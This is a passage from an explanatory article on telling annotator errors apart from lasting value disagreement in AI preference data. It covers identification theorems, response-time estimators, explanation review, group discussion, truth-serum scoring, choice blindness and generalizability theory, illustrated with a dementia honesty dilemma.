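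The average weight, E[β], is zero in both populations. The average square, E[β²], is 4 for the opposed camps and 0 for people without preferences, but it appears only in the second formula. The even powers of β all cancel when there are two answers, however far we extend the expansion, but every power remains when there are three, so we can learn the average of each one.

#### The conditions

The general theorem comes from a 2012 paper by the economist Jeremy Fox and co-authors, which Chidambaram and colleagues apply to preference data. One choice per person from at least three answers identifies the distribution of β under these conditions:

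- Rewards are linear in known features, and the noise has the logit form.
- The features of the answers vary over a continuous range around zero.
- The answers that people see are unrelated to their weights, as when a developer assigns items at random.
- The averages of the powers of β don't grow too fast. Normal, uniform and exponential distributions all satisfy this condition.

No single prompt provides the required variation. Three fixed answers to the dementia prompt give only two independent shares, and many distributions of β would fit them. A developer has to pool many prompts and assume that each person gives honesty the same weight in all of them. Someone who would tell the grandmother the truth but praise a child's bad drawing violates that assumption, unless another feature captures the difference.

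The theorem separates preference from noise by assuming the form of the noise. Logit choice adds an independent random shock, drawn from one particular distribution, to the reward of each answer. Suppose that each person's weight is 2 on some days and −2 on others. A single choice from each person would give exactly the same 44/12/44 split as the two camps, even though the differences between people would be temporary. The theorem would correctly recover the weights at the moment of choice, but a developer would have to ask people again to learn whether those weights last.

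#### The experiment

Chidambaram and colleagues tested the third option in their experiment with three simulated personalities. The two opposite types each made up 30% of the pool. Each annotator chose once between short self-descriptions, such as "act wild and crazy". The researchers sorted the annotators with EM-DPO, which trains one chatbot per type. The table gives the accuracy of the best resulting model for each personality.

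| Method | First personality | Its opposite | Third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| EM-DPO, two options | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| EM-DPO, three options | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Separate models, personalities known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

The third option helped both opposed types and slightly hurt the remaining type. Accuracy stayed far below what the researchers reached when they knew each annotator's personality and had plenty of data, so the types were still hard to find in practice, though identifiable in principle. The simulated annotators also chose with exactly the noise that the theorem assumes, and real people may not. Under logit choice, adding a third answer never changes the ratio between one person's probabilities of choosing the first two, but "change the subject" might take most of its probability from "he is out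 for now", which it resembles.

### Confidence ratings

Annotators can also report how sure they are. If a pool splits evenly and everyone is unsure, wavering is the more likely explanation, while high confidence on both sides suggests two groups with different views. This assumes that confident people would give the same answer again. A developer can check by having annotators label a sample of items again, ideally for each annotator, because some people call themselves "very sure" of everything.

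Confidence is a poor guide to error. Among the 30 people who chose B in the earlier breakdown, the five who answered in anger were probably very sure. The six who expect the grandmother to remember may be sure too, and the four who pressed the wrong key would report their confidence in the answer they thought they had given. Dropping low-confidence labels would keep most of these mistakes and might remove a few of the 15 principled votes, those from people who feel drawn to both answers. Asking for confidence in the facts and in the judgment separately would help only where people doubt their facts.

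### Response times

The time an annotator takes to answer can indicate the strength of a preference without an extra question. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people decide faster when they clearly prefer one option. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) uses this regularity to weaken the assumptions an analyst must make about noise.

The paper starts from a known negative result. Let v be how much more an annotator values A than B at the moment of choice. Choices show only how often v is positive, not its average, so A can win the vote even when a few strong preferences for B give B the higher average value. In the paper's example, people choose between a sure payment of 1 and a one-in-20 chance of winning 20. Their attitudes to risk vary, and 60% take the sure payment, but the gamble has a slightly higher average utility because the people who prefer it do so strongly.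 Without some assumption about how v is distributed, such as symmetry around its average, no vote share can show which option has the higher average utility.

Now assume that people decide faster the larger v is in either direction. Let p be the share who choose A, and let F_A(t) and F_B(t) be the fractions of A choices and B choices that people make within time t. The theorem is that A has at least as high an average utility as B if

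p·F_A(t) ≥ (1 − p)·F_B(t) for every t.

In other words, A must be ahead at every moment, counting only the choices made so far. Everyone who has chosen A by time t has v ≥ s, for some positive s, and everyone who has chosen B by then has v ≤ −s. The condition therefore means P(v ≥ s) is at least P(v ≤ −s) for every s. The average of v is the total of P(v ≥ s) − P(v ≤ −s) over all positive s, so it cannot be negative.

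If 10 annotators chose A and 4 chose B in the first ten seconds, and A stayed ahead throughout, a 70/30 vote for A would also imply a higher average utility for A. If 5 chose A and 12 chose B in the first ten seconds, the condition would fail and the theorem would support no conclusion. It also supports none in the gambling example, where an analyst who assumed symmetry would have reached the wrong answer.

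The theorem doesn't show how much of the disagreement is persistent. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues note that v can vary because people differ or because one person's tastes fluctuate, and the mathematics is the same in both cases. They also suggest calling choices of the less preferred option "revealed errors". The term makes sense for one person who chooses repeatedly, but in a pool of annotators it would label the 15 principled votes for B as errors.

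#### Estimating the average preference

The drift-diffusion model, which is standard in psychology, makes more specific predictions. Evidence about the two answers accumulates as a random walk that drifts toward A or B at an average speed v. The person chooses A when the walk reaches a boundary at b and B when it reaches −b, so a larger b means more caution. Choices then follow the Bradley-Terry model with a reward gap of 2bv, and the mean decision time is (b/v)·tanh(bv).

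These times can distinguish between two explanations of the earlier 70/30 split that imply opposite average preferences. In the table, b = 1 and the units of time are arbitrary.

| Pool | Average reward gap | Mean time for A votes | Mean time for B votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a gap of 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 80% have a gap of 1.95, 20% a gap of −10 | −0.44 | 0.77 | 0.39 |

In the second pool, votes for B are about twice as fast because most come from people with a strong preference. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) use response times to build an estimator that needs only one anonymous choice per person. They count each choice as 1 or −1 and multiply it by a weight that is large for very fast responses. They prove that only one smooth weighting makes the result equal v on average for every possible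 v. Averaging over the pool then gives the average preference, whatever mixture of people it contains. They estimate b from the same response times.

The test used 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller payment today and a larger one after a delay of up to a year. The target was the average of 98 individual estimates of how much each person cared about money and delay. With 5,000 anonymous choices, the estimate that used response times had a cosine similarity to the target of about 0.998, an angular error of about 3.6 degrees. Without response times, the similarity leveled off at 0.993 to 0.994, an error of about 6.5 degrees. The gain was modest, on a problem with only two features where the ordinary method already did well.

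Other researchers use response times to learn rewards more efficiently. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) gives a training method in which small errors in the response-time model don't bias the rewards. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that a model can't adapt to every new type of annotator from a few binary labels in its prompt, and that adding response times removes this obstacle. But Echenique and colleagues point out that the standard preference datasets for language models don't record response times.

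#### Slow readers and careful people

Chatbot answers take time to read, which creates a problem that choices between two payments do not have. At 250 words a minute, an extra 200 words add 48 seconds, which could easily exceed the time the decision takes. If every item adds the same reading time, Echenique and colleagues can estimate and subtract it. Without that correction, their estimate of b grows without limit as the data accumulate. They leave open the case in which reading times vary unpredictably and each person answers only once. For differences in answer length, they suggest adding a feature to the reward model. *ResponseRank* (2025) treats speed as a signal of preference strength but also warns that the relationship is complicated.

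People also differ in caution. In the second pool above, suppose the minority choose B just as reliably but are twice as cautious, with b = 2 and v = −2.5. Their mean decision time rises from 0.20 to 0.80, slightly longer than the majority's, so their strong preference looks mild. Echenique and colleagues prove that when b varies, their basic estimate of it converges on the lowest value in the pool, so the method treats every annotator as no more cautious than the least cautious one. A developer can estimate b separately for groups likely to differ, such as people working on different tasks, but caution also varies within such groups.

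Fast answers can be wrong in ways that correcting for reading or caution would not catch. The fact-checker who misread "better" as "more accurate" needs only to spot the falsehood in answer A, so he may choose B within seconds and feel certain. His colleague who opposes all lying may answer as quickly and with the same certainty.

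## Asking for reasons, review and discussion

If we asked the fact-checker and his colleague why they chose B, he would point to the falsehood in answer A, while she would object to the deception. The six annotators who expect the grandmother to remember might mention that belief, and the developer could correct it. Asking for reasons can therefore reveal lasting mistakes that repeating the question would not. But people are good at producing reasons, even for choices they didn't make.

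### Explaining a label and judging the explanation later

In *VARIERR NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) built the VariErr dataset to separate errors from legitimate variation. Annotators read a premise and decided whether it made a second statement, the hypothesis, true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). The four annotators were master's students in computational linguistics and one of the researchers.

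In the first round, annotators gave each of 500 items one or more labels and explained each label in one sentence. At least a month later, they saw all the labels and explanations for each item, including their own, without names, and judged whether each explanation made sense for its label.

In one item, the premise is that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents each. The hypothesis is that preprints can cost as much as $5.

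| Annotator | Label and explanation in round 1 | Author's verdict in round 2 | Other annotators who accepted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neutral: the text gives only the lowest price | Accepted | 3 of 3 |
| 2 | Contradiction: the price is 5 or 6 cents, not $5 | Rejected | 2 of 3 |
| 3 | Neutral: the text gives no maximum | Accepted | 3 of 3 |
| 4 | Entailment: a piece of newspaper costs 5 dollars | Rejected | 0 of 3 |

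A label counts as an error if no annotator who gave it still accepts their own explanation. By this rule, "contradiction" and "entailment" are errors here, and "neutral" is not. If the other annotators had decided by majority, "contradiction" would also have counted as valid. Annotator 2 may have realized after reading the other explanations that "as low as" sets no upper limit.

The annotators wrote 1,933 explanations and made 7,732 judgments about them. Counting each label once per item, they had given 878 labels, of which 129 (14.7%) were errors. The error rate would probably be lower in an ordinary dataset, because Weber-Genzel and colleagues drew their items from a collection on which earlier annotators had disagreed. Much of the disagreement remained after the review, and items still had 1.5 valid labels on average.

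The rule is designed to find the valid labels for an item, not to check each annotator's vote. If one annotator chooses "neutral" by mistake and another stands by that label, it still counts as valid and the mistake goes unnoticed. To check individual votes, a developer would have to look at the explanations. In the second round, annotators did not accept 11% of their own explanations.

A similar review of the dementia item, in which annotators see each other's reasons, could correct both the false belief about the grandmother's memory and the fact-checker's misreading. But annotators can accept an explanation without holding the view it supports. Annotators 3 and 4 accepted the explanation for "contradiction", although neither had given that label. Similarly, someone who prefers the comforting answer can agree that "it is wrong to deceive her" is a sensible reason for B. To find out who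 holds the view, a developer would also have to ask annotators whether they would still choose the same label.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, used VariErr to separate errors by source. They found evidence of errors due to difficult items, stable tendencies of particular annotators, and temporary circumstances such as fatigue. In one version of their framework, each annotator has their own true label, and they offer a test of whether this version or a single shared truth fits a task better.

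### Can software find the errors?

The two rounds took each annotator about 41 hours, so the four together spent roughly 20 minutes on each item. Weber-Genzel and colleagues therefore tested whether methods that needed less annotator time could find the 129 errors. Each method ranked the 878 labels from most to least suspicious.

| Method of ranking | Errors among the 100 most suspicious labels |
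|---|---|
| Random order | 15 |
| Low average probability from a small language model during training | 24 |
| Few votes from 100 crowd workers | 35 |
| Few votes from the four annotators | 42 |
| GPT-4's judgment of the explanations | 46 |
| Few approvals from the other annotators | 47 |

GPT-4, a leading model at the time, nearly matched the other annotators on this measure but did worse over the whole ranking. The best overall ranking came from sorting labels by the four annotators' votes and using the small model to break ties.

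The false alarms are a bigger problem for minority views. Of the 54 valid labels among GPT-4's top 100, at least 43 belonged to items with more than one valid label. A developer who deleted all 100 would remove 46 errors and almost as many defensible answers to contested items.

*EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) replaced the annotators with language models in both rounds. The models wrote explanations for nearly all three labels on every item, whereas people had explained an average of 1.76 labels per item. The models then scored their own explanations from 0 to 1. Their average scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.85 when they were given one explanation at a time, but fell to between 0.50 and 0.73 when they were given all their explanations for an item together.

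Removing the labels that the models rejected improved a classifier's predictions of the distribution of people's answers more than removing the labels that the human annotators rejected. This result is useful for cleaning data, but it doesn't show whether the rejected labels were noise or value disagreement. Only the annotator can withdraw a label, even if a language model can judge whether it is defensible. If the model judges a minority's reasons to be weak, it will reject labels that those annotators would keep.

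### Annotators sort their own disagreements

Two labels that still differ after review may not conflict. In *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) asked three annotators per language to describe the main toxic implication of Reddit comments. One commenter wondered whether an earthquake in Turkey was God's punishment for the president's turn away from secularism. One annotator recorded that harm had come to Muslim Turks, and another that the president had behaved badly. The comment implies both, so the annotators had chosen different implications to describe.

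The three English annotators reviewed their answers for 47 comments. They corrected their mistakes and sorted the remaining disagreements into compatible answers, subjective differences in how they read the comment, and conflicts that were neither. The table shows the results for four of the questions, as percentages of the 47 comments.

| Question | Same answer at first | Error | Compatible answers | Subjective readings | Other conflict |
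|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom is the claim about? | 68% | 6% | 11% | 13% | 2% |
| Is the claim positive or negative? | 55% | 21% | 2% | 6% | 15% |
| Is it about a situation, a quality or behavior? | 38% | 11% | 23% | 15% | 13% |
| Is it about the past, present or future? | 34% | 4% | 38% | 19% | 4% |

When a disagreement had several causes, the table counts it in the rightmost column that applies. Errors caused nearly half of the disagreements about whether a claim was positive or negative, but only about one in 16 of those about time. The error rate for one question is therefore a poor predictor of the rate for another, even when the same people answer both about the same comments.

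We can learn little about values from these results. Schouten and colleagues included only comments for which the annotators agreed on the first few questions, such as whether the comment might be toxic at all. The remaining disagreements were mostly about what a comment implied. The annotators also classified their own disagreements, partly through discussion, and people who work together may prefer to call each other's answers compatible rather than wrong.

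### What discussion resolves

Discussion lets annotators question each other's reasons. In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues, 2018), 316 online workers labeled short texts. One task was to decide whether a product review was sarcastic, and the other whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a place.

Workers first answered privately. The researchers then put them in groups of three with one dissenter, and the groups discussed the item in two rounds of text chat under pseudonyms. Finally, each worker privately chose one of the two labels or "irresolvable". A disagreement counted as resolved only if everyone left in the group chose the same label.

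The researchers fitted a statistical model to 308 groups. About a third of the groups had lost a member, leaving two people who disagreed. The table shows the size of the effects using the model's coefficients and a hypothetical group with a 60% chance of resolving its disagreement.

| Change to the group | New chance of resolution |
|---|---|
| Everyone attributes the disagreement to personal taste | 15% |
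| Everyone attributes it to contradictory evidence in the text | 25% |
| Everyone attributes it to an unclear definition | 26% |
| Two people outnumber one, instead of one facing one | 43% |

The first three effects are hard to interpret because workers named the cause of their disagreement after the discussion. A group might have called the question a matter of taste because it had failed to agree. The kind of task made no significant difference, although the sarcasm task is the more subjective one.

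Experts also fail to resolve many disagreements. *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication* (Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues, 2019) reports a study in which 36 sleep specialists, in panels of three, classified 10,349 half-minute recordings by stage of sleep. Panel members disagreed on 4,543 of them and then took turns reviewing those recordings. Each member saw the others' labels and any reasons given so far, and cited the guideline rules that supported their own decision. After all three had done so, 1,667 disagreements (37%) remained.

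Disagreements were more likely to last when panel members had different levels of experience or came from different regions. The best predictors were differences in which features of the recording they cited, such as slow brain waves. People who still see different things in a recording will usually label it differently, so a disagreement can persist after careful argument without involving values. A developer who treated every unresolved dispute as a moral one would count many of these 1,667 cases as moral disputes.

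#### Unsure people and opposed people

Before starting a discussion, it helps to know whether people are unsure of their own answers or sure of opposite ones. In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) measured this by asking annotators for a range of acceptable ratings instead of a single number. Suppose annotators rate how honest an answer to the granddaughter should be, from 0 to 1. Two people who accept 0.1 to 0.9 and 0.2 to 0.8 are unsure, while two who accept 0 to 0.2 and 0.8 to 1 disagree. Chen and Zhang measure ambiguity by the average width of the ranges, and disagreement by comparing the ranges' actual overlap to the overlap expected by chance.

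Oddly, their disagreement score ranks people who disagree most firmly below those who disagree more hesitantly. When two ranges don't overlap, the score equals their average width, so ranges of 0 to 0.2 and 0.8 to 1 score 0.2. If both people become more certain and narrow their ranges to 0 to 0.02 and 0.98 to 1, the score falls to 0.02. The score still separates them from people who agree, whose scores are negative.

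The researchers tested two remedies on 50 word pairs, which workers rated for similarity, and 50 online comments, which workers rated for toxicity. The first added context, such as the post a comment replied to. The second added guidelines that separate groups of workers had written after discussing their disagreements. New workers then rated the items.

| | Word similarity | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
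| Fall in ambiguity with context, for the most ambiguous tenth of items | 21.4% | 25.7% |
| Fall in disagreement with guidelines, for the most disputed tenth | 22.2% | 11.2% |

A tenth of 50 is only five items, and extreme scores tend to fall on a second measurement. However, disagreement did not fall significantly in the new ratings with the other remedy, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole effect. When applied to every item, the guidelines had no significant effect on disagreement, and context seemed to increase it slightly.

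Under one of the new guidelines, statements about policies rather than people are not toxic. Raters who follow that rule will agree more often, whatever they think of it, so the fall in disagreement doesn't mean that anyone changed their mind.

### Predicting other people's answers

A developer can also ask annotators to predict how others will answer. Dražen Prelec proposed a scoring method based on such predictions in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004). Prelec, Seung and McCoy used the same idea to choose between answers in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017). Their rule selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people give than the group predicted on average.

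Suppose annotators are asked whether the grandmother will remember tomorrow that her husband has died. The correct answer is no, but only 40% of them know this. Suppose also that they all start by considering it equally likely that patients like her do or don't remember such news. If these patients do remember, the annotators expect 90% of people to answer yes. If they don't, the annotators still expect 60% to answer yes, because most people would remember such news themselves.

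Each person then treats their own opinion as evidence. By Bayes' rule, someone who answers yes gives the first case a probability of 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6, so they predict that 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78% will answer yes. Someone who answers no gives the first case a probability of 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4) = 0.2 and predicts 66%.

| Answer | Actual share | Predicted by those who answer yes | Predicted by those who answer no | Average prediction |
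|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 60% | 78% | 66% | 73% |
| No | 40% | 22% | 34% | 27% |

"No" loses the vote but is surprisingly popular, so the rule selects the correct answer. This works because the actual share of "yes" votes is 60% if the truth is no and 90% if the truth is yes, and each person predicts a share between the two, depending on how likely they consider each case. The average prediction is therefore too high if the truth is no and too low if it is yes.

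The truth serum uses the same comparison to reward honest answers. If a person gives answer k and predicts a share yⱼ for each answer j, their score is

ln(xₖ / ȳₖ) + α · Σⱼ xⱼ · ln(yⱼ / xⱼ),

where xⱼ is the actual share of answer j, ȳₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for k, and α is a positive weight. The first term rewards surprisingly popular answers. In the example, it is 0.42 for "no" and −0.20 for "yes". The second term penalizes inaccurate predictions and is zero for a perfect one.

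Prelec proved that, in a large enough group that shares the same starting assumptions, answering honestly is each person's best strategy if everyone else is honest. The intuition is that people who hold an opinion usually think it is more common than other people do, so they expect their own answer to be more common than the group predicts on average.

#### What predictions show about values

Now suppose that 30% of annotators choose the honest answer to the dementia item, while annotators predict 20% on average. Honesty is surprisingly popular, but we can't conclude that it is right. The argument for the factual question assumed that more people answer no if no is true, which is reasonable because facts about dementia influence what people believe. Someone who thinks there are moral facts could argue that moral facts influence beliefs too. But the developer would then have to assume how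 strong that influence is, and there are no agreed moral answers to check the assumption against. Without it, the result shows only that honesty has more supporters than people expect, perhaps because its supporters keep quiet.

The truth serum is more useful here because it rewards sincere answers instead of selecting a correct one. It could encourage an annotator with an unpopular view to report it. But the fact-checker is also sincere, so the serum would not expose his mistake.

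His prediction of how others will vote might show that he misread the task. If he thinks the task is about accuracy, he will expect almost everyone to choose B, while his colleague may know that most people would comfort the grandmother. But a slip can look like a knowing dissent, because someone who meant to press A but pressed B will also predict that most people chose A. People also overestimate how many others agree with them. In the 2018 experiment by Schaekermann and colleagues, fewer than 1% of workers expected most people to disagree with them. Workers were somewhat better than chance at predicting agreement on the factual task, but not on the sarcasm task. The colleague might therefore expect most people to share her view even if she read the task correctly.

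### Defending a choice one did not make

Asking people for reasons assumes that they know what they chose and why. Experiments on choice blindness cast doubt on this. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people chose the better of two chatbot answers and then explained their choice. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. Participants detected only 9% of these 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 detected none.

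One participant had preferred an answer that used the planet Venus to explain why Lucifer is called the morning star. On the next page, that answer had been swapped for one that described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate. When participants missed a swap, their explanations were similar in length and timing to genuine ones, so a developer could not use either to tell them apart.

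A misclick has the same effect as a swap. If the annotators who pressed B by accident on the dementia item are then shown only answer B and asked why it is better, some may notice the mistake, but others may write a thoughtful defense of honesty. Asking for a reason would then make an accidental click look like a value judgment.

Participants saw only one of the two texts when they explained their choice, and they may not have remembered which unfamiliar text was which. Some explanations of undetected swaps still matched the original choice, so those participants may have kept their preference without noticing the swap. Participants also agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, so many preferences may have been weak. Wu cites earlier research on moral and political attitudes in which people detected 33% to 50% of the changes as they happened. Convictions therefore seem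 harder to swap than opinions about chatbot answers, but people still missed at least half of the changes.

Swaps can also change what people want. Wu cites experiments in which people's later choices between faces followed the false record, and in which reversing people's political answers shifted their voting intentions. A developer therefore can't use secret swaps as a harmless test of conviction, because they may change the view being tested.

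#### Conformity and eloquence

An annotator may also change an answer to agree with the group. In early face-to-face sessions with sleep specialists, Schaekermann and colleagues noticed that the most dominant people, or those who seemed most expert, sometimes swayed the others. They therefore hid the specialists' identities in the main study.

The 2018 experiment tested for conformity in groups where two people outnumbered one. About half of these groups adopted the majority's label, which the researchers took as evidence that their design discouraged groupthink. This is weak evidence, because the other half includes every group that failed to agree. The result could be the same if half of the dissenters gave in to pressure and no majority member ever changed sides. The researchers had also offered a bonus when a whole group gave the expert answer, which rewarded agreement.

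The task about people and places gives better evidence against pure conformity, because some of its items had known answers. Workers became more accurate after discussion, but not after only seeing that others disagreed. The arguments seem to have mattered more than the disagreement itself, although only 26 people saw the disagreement without a discussion.

When annotators must explain their labels, a reviewer may accept a view because its supporter writes well. Someone who feels strongly that lying to the grandmother is wrong may be unable to say why. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) found that VariErr's four annotators differed in how they wrote their explanations as well as in the labels they used.

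In the 2018 discussions, groups were more likely to agree when one member wrote much more than another. On questions with a known answer, those groups were also more likely to agree on that answer, perhaps because the person who knew it had more to explain, but writing more is no evidence of being right on a moral question.

#### Private review before discussion

To catch misclicks, a developer can show both answers again and ask the annotator to choose again before showing the original label. Annotators can then privately review the facts and other people's reasons. The review should present each distinct reason once, because a list with seven explanations for A and three for B reveals how people voted. Afterward, annotators can discuss the item under pseudonyms and then privately give a final answer, with "we still disagree" as an option. Payment should not depend on agreement.

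Keeping each annotator's label from every stage helps show why it changed. If one of the six annotators switches to A after reading how dementia affects memory, a false belief probably explains the original vote. If one of the 15 principled annotators switches only after meeting two people who disagree, the cause may be a good argument or social pressure, so the developer should keep the earlier label as well.

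Less eloquent annotators could write their own reasons and also choose from reasons others have written. The form should then ask separately whether a reason is sensible and whether it is theirs, since people readily accept reasons for labels they didn't give. The second answer is still a self-report and can be mistaken, because someone who has just read a good argument for honesty may sincerely believe it was their reason all along.

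## Planning a collection and judging each item

The four VariErr annotators together spent about 20 minutes on each item, and few projects can spend that much time on every label. A faster plan is to ask many people a simple question about every item, and use repeats, abstentions and requests for reasons only on the items that need them.

1. Decide what counts as an error. The developer might count only slips, or false beliefs too. The labels can't settle this later, so no project can skip it. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* also recommends a small pilot study, in which researchers check whether the task design or the guidelines caused the disagreements.
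2. Store a pseudonymous identity with every label. The developer needs it to find blocs, match repeats and calculate realistic error margins. In simulated comparisons of AI models, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that ignoring annotators' behavior across items makes p-values much too small, so chance differences look significant. Identities are unnecessary only if each person labels one item once.
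3. Recruit enough people from small groups. With random recruiting, it takes about 310 annotators to be 95% sure of including ten from a group that makes up 5% of the population. Recruiting extra members of the group is cheaper, and the developer can give their labels less weight when estimating overall vote shares. This step matters little for items with a checkable answer.
4. Collect a few single labels on every item, perhaps ten. They will include at least one dissent on 97% of items with a 30% minority, but on only 65% of items with a 10% minority, so some unanimous items should go on to the next step too. A developer who already knows which items are contested can start there.
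5. Add repeats and abstentions on a subset. Repeats give τ, the persistent disagreement, and an abstention option gives α, the share of answers that express no preference. Saravanan and colleagues show that one form can provide both. If people answer the abstention form twice, the covariance of their answers, scored 1, 0 and −1, is τ. The developer can skip this step if the results would not change what happens to the item.
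6. Ask people who dissent both times for their reasons, which can separate convictions from lasting mistakes. If hardly anyone dissents twice, a few interviews are enough to learn whether people are misreading the item or feel torn.

Choosing whom to recruit is partly a moral decision. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design*, treat whose perspectives to include and preserve as a design question. Demographic quotas are only a partial answer. *Who and What?* (2026) suggests that much of the variation in labels comes from how individuals react to particular items, more than from annotators' characteristics or the items alone. Including a few dilemmas in the sign-up form could help a developer find people with less common views.

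*Collect, Measure, Repeat* (2023) offers a practical test for deciding how many single labels to collect. The test draws random sets of raters, 100 times for each set size, and looks for the size at which the agreement score stops varying much. It shows when the score is stable but doesn't explain why people disagree.

Collecting ten single labels for each of 1,000 items produces 10,000 labels. If 100 items go on to step 5 and 64 people answer the abstention form twice for each item, that adds 12,800 labels. Asking 20 repeat dissenters for their reasons on each of 50 items adds 1,000 responses. Whether 64 people per item are enough depends on how sure the developer wants to be.

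### The price of a guarantee

Saravanan and colleagues use thresholds for α and τ to decide what the developer does next. If α is above its threshold, the developer asks further questions. Otherwise, the developer personalizes the model if τ is above its threshold and denoises the labels if it isn't. They check α first so that the developer doesn't commit to either remedy while many people have no preference.

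They then prove how much data is enough to get every decision right. Let Q be the number of items and δ the acceptable chance of at least one wrong decision. The margin Γ is the smallest distance between any item's true α or τ and its threshold. For each item, it is enough to collect

- (32/Γ²)·ln(6Q/δ) repeat pairs,
- (128/Γ²)·ln(6Q/δ) single labels, and
- (2/Γ²)·ln(6Q/δ) labels with an abstention option.

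With 100 items, a margin of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the logarithm is 9.39. The formulas give 30,057 repeat pairs, 120,226 single labels and 1,879 abstention labels per item. Each pair takes two answers, so the 100 items need about 18 million answers. At a minute each, they would take 300,000 hours, or about 150 years of full-time work.

In simulation, the rule that combined repeats and abstentions was reliable with far less data than its guarantee requires. Each of the 360 simulated items had 512 single labels, between 2 and 64 repeat pairs, and as many abstention labels as repeat pairs. Both thresholds were 0.15, and every item's α and τ were each either 0.02 or 0.35, so the smallest margin was 0.13. At that margin, the guarantee would require about 20,000 repeat pairs per item.

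Part of the gap arises because the guarantee covers the chance that all the decisions are right at once, while the simulation measured the average share of right decisions. The proof is also conservative in ways that greatly increase the data required. It allows the estimate of τ to be off by only half the margin, although any error smaller than the full margin would leave the decision unchanged. Using nearly the full margin would cut all three numbers by a factor of almost four. The proof also divides the allowed error between the repeats and the single labels and bounds each part with Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for bounded data of any variance.

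Typical errors are smaller, and Saravanan and colleagues give exact variances for calculating them. The average product of two answers by the same person has a standard error of √((1 − ν²)/n), where ν = μ² + τ and n is the number of repeat pairs. For the dementia item with τ = 0.48, ν is 0.64, so 64 pairs give a standard error of 0.10. Estimating the vote share from 512 single labels adds only slightly to this error, so the estimate of τ is very unlikely to fall below 0.15.

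The same amount of data is less reliable near the threshold. An item with the same vote share but a τ of 0.02 has a standard error of about 0.13, so its estimate would wrongly exceed 0.15 about 15% of the time. The table compares the guarantee with a normal approximation based on the exact variances, for items with a 70/30 split and a margin of 0.1 around the threshold for τ.

| Aim | Repeat pairs per item | Single labels per item |
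|---|---|---|
| 95% chance of being right about one item, typical errors | 300 | 1,000 |
| 95% chance of being right about all 100 items, typical errors | 1,300 | 3,000 |
| The same for all 100 items, guaranteed | 30,057 | 120,226 |

Even 300 pairs per item are too many for most projects. The simulation also used artificial items and annotators with no memory of their first answers.

More data will not correct a badly chosen threshold. Suppose 3% of annotators always choose B and everyone else always chooses A. All the disagreement is persistent, but τ is only 4 × 0.03 × 0.97, or about 0.12. A threshold of 0.15 would send the item to be denoised, and the minority's view would be lost. A developer who wants to protect small minorities could divide τ by the total variance of the labels, 1 − μ². In this example the ratio is 1, its maximum.

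### Pooling across items

A developer who needs to know only how much disagreement persists across a whole file can combine the repeats from many items. Generalizability theory, a method from psychological and educational testing, splits the variance of the scores into components. For labels, the model is

label = overall mean + person + item + person-by-item + residual.

Suppose every item offers an honest answer, scored 1, and a comforting one, scored −1, and annotators choose each half the time overall. The person component reflects how much more some annotators favor honesty than others do across all items. The item component reflects how much more often annotators choose honesty on some items than on others. The person-by-item component covers an annotator's stable reactions to particular items, such as a conviction about dementia that doesn't show in the annotator's other answers. The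 residual is momentary variation.

A developer can find the components by comparing pairs of labels. The table uses invented numbers.

| Pair of labels | Components that the labels share | Covariance |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator, two items | Person | 0.10 |
| Two annotators, one item | Item | 0.20 |
| One annotator, one item, asked twice | Person, item and person-by-item | 0.60 |
| A label with itself (the total variance) | All four | 1.00 |

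The person-by-item component is 0.60 − 0.10 − 0.20 = 0.30, and the residual is 1.00 − 0.60 = 0.40. Without repeats, the third row is missing, and the developer knows only that these two components add up to 0.70. The residual then contains the person-by-task interaction as well as any remaining variation, as *Enhancing generalizability theory with mixed‐effects models for heteroscedasticity in psychological measurement* explains. The average τ is the sum of the person and person-by-item components, which is 0.40 here. Without repeats, the developer could only place it between 0.10 and 0.80.

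The person-by-item component can be large in real data. *Decomposing Public Opinion Variation into Ideology, Idiosyncrasy and Instability* used repeated answers to questions on prominent American political issues. On average, a single left-right dimension accounted for about a seventh of the variation, stable individual preferences for three sevenths, and unstable answers for the other three sevenths. Adding a second ideological dimension doubled ideology's share. A developer who linked people's answers across issues but never repeated a question would have found the ideology but could have mistaken the stable individual preferences for noise.

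*Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) measured the variance components for ratings of emojis that language models had chosen to go with sentences. Annotators accounted for 29.1% of the random variance, items 7.3%, the interaction between them 22.9%, and the residual 32.6%. There were only three annotators, so these shares may not hold for other people, and dropping any one of the three could change which model ranked first.

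*A Multivariate Generalizability Theory Approach to College Students' Evaluation of Teaching* describes two stages of such work. A generalizability study estimates the components, and a decision study uses them to plan how precise a measurement will be. Suppose a developer can afford 20 labels per item and wants to rank items by how strongly people favor honesty. With the invented components, 20 annotators who answer once give a reliability of

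0.20 / (0.20 + 0.70/20) = 0.85.

Ten annotators who answer twice give 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.30/10 + 0.40/20) = 0.80. Adding new annotators is therefore better than repeating questions for estimating vote shares, and a developer should repeat only enough questions to separate the components.

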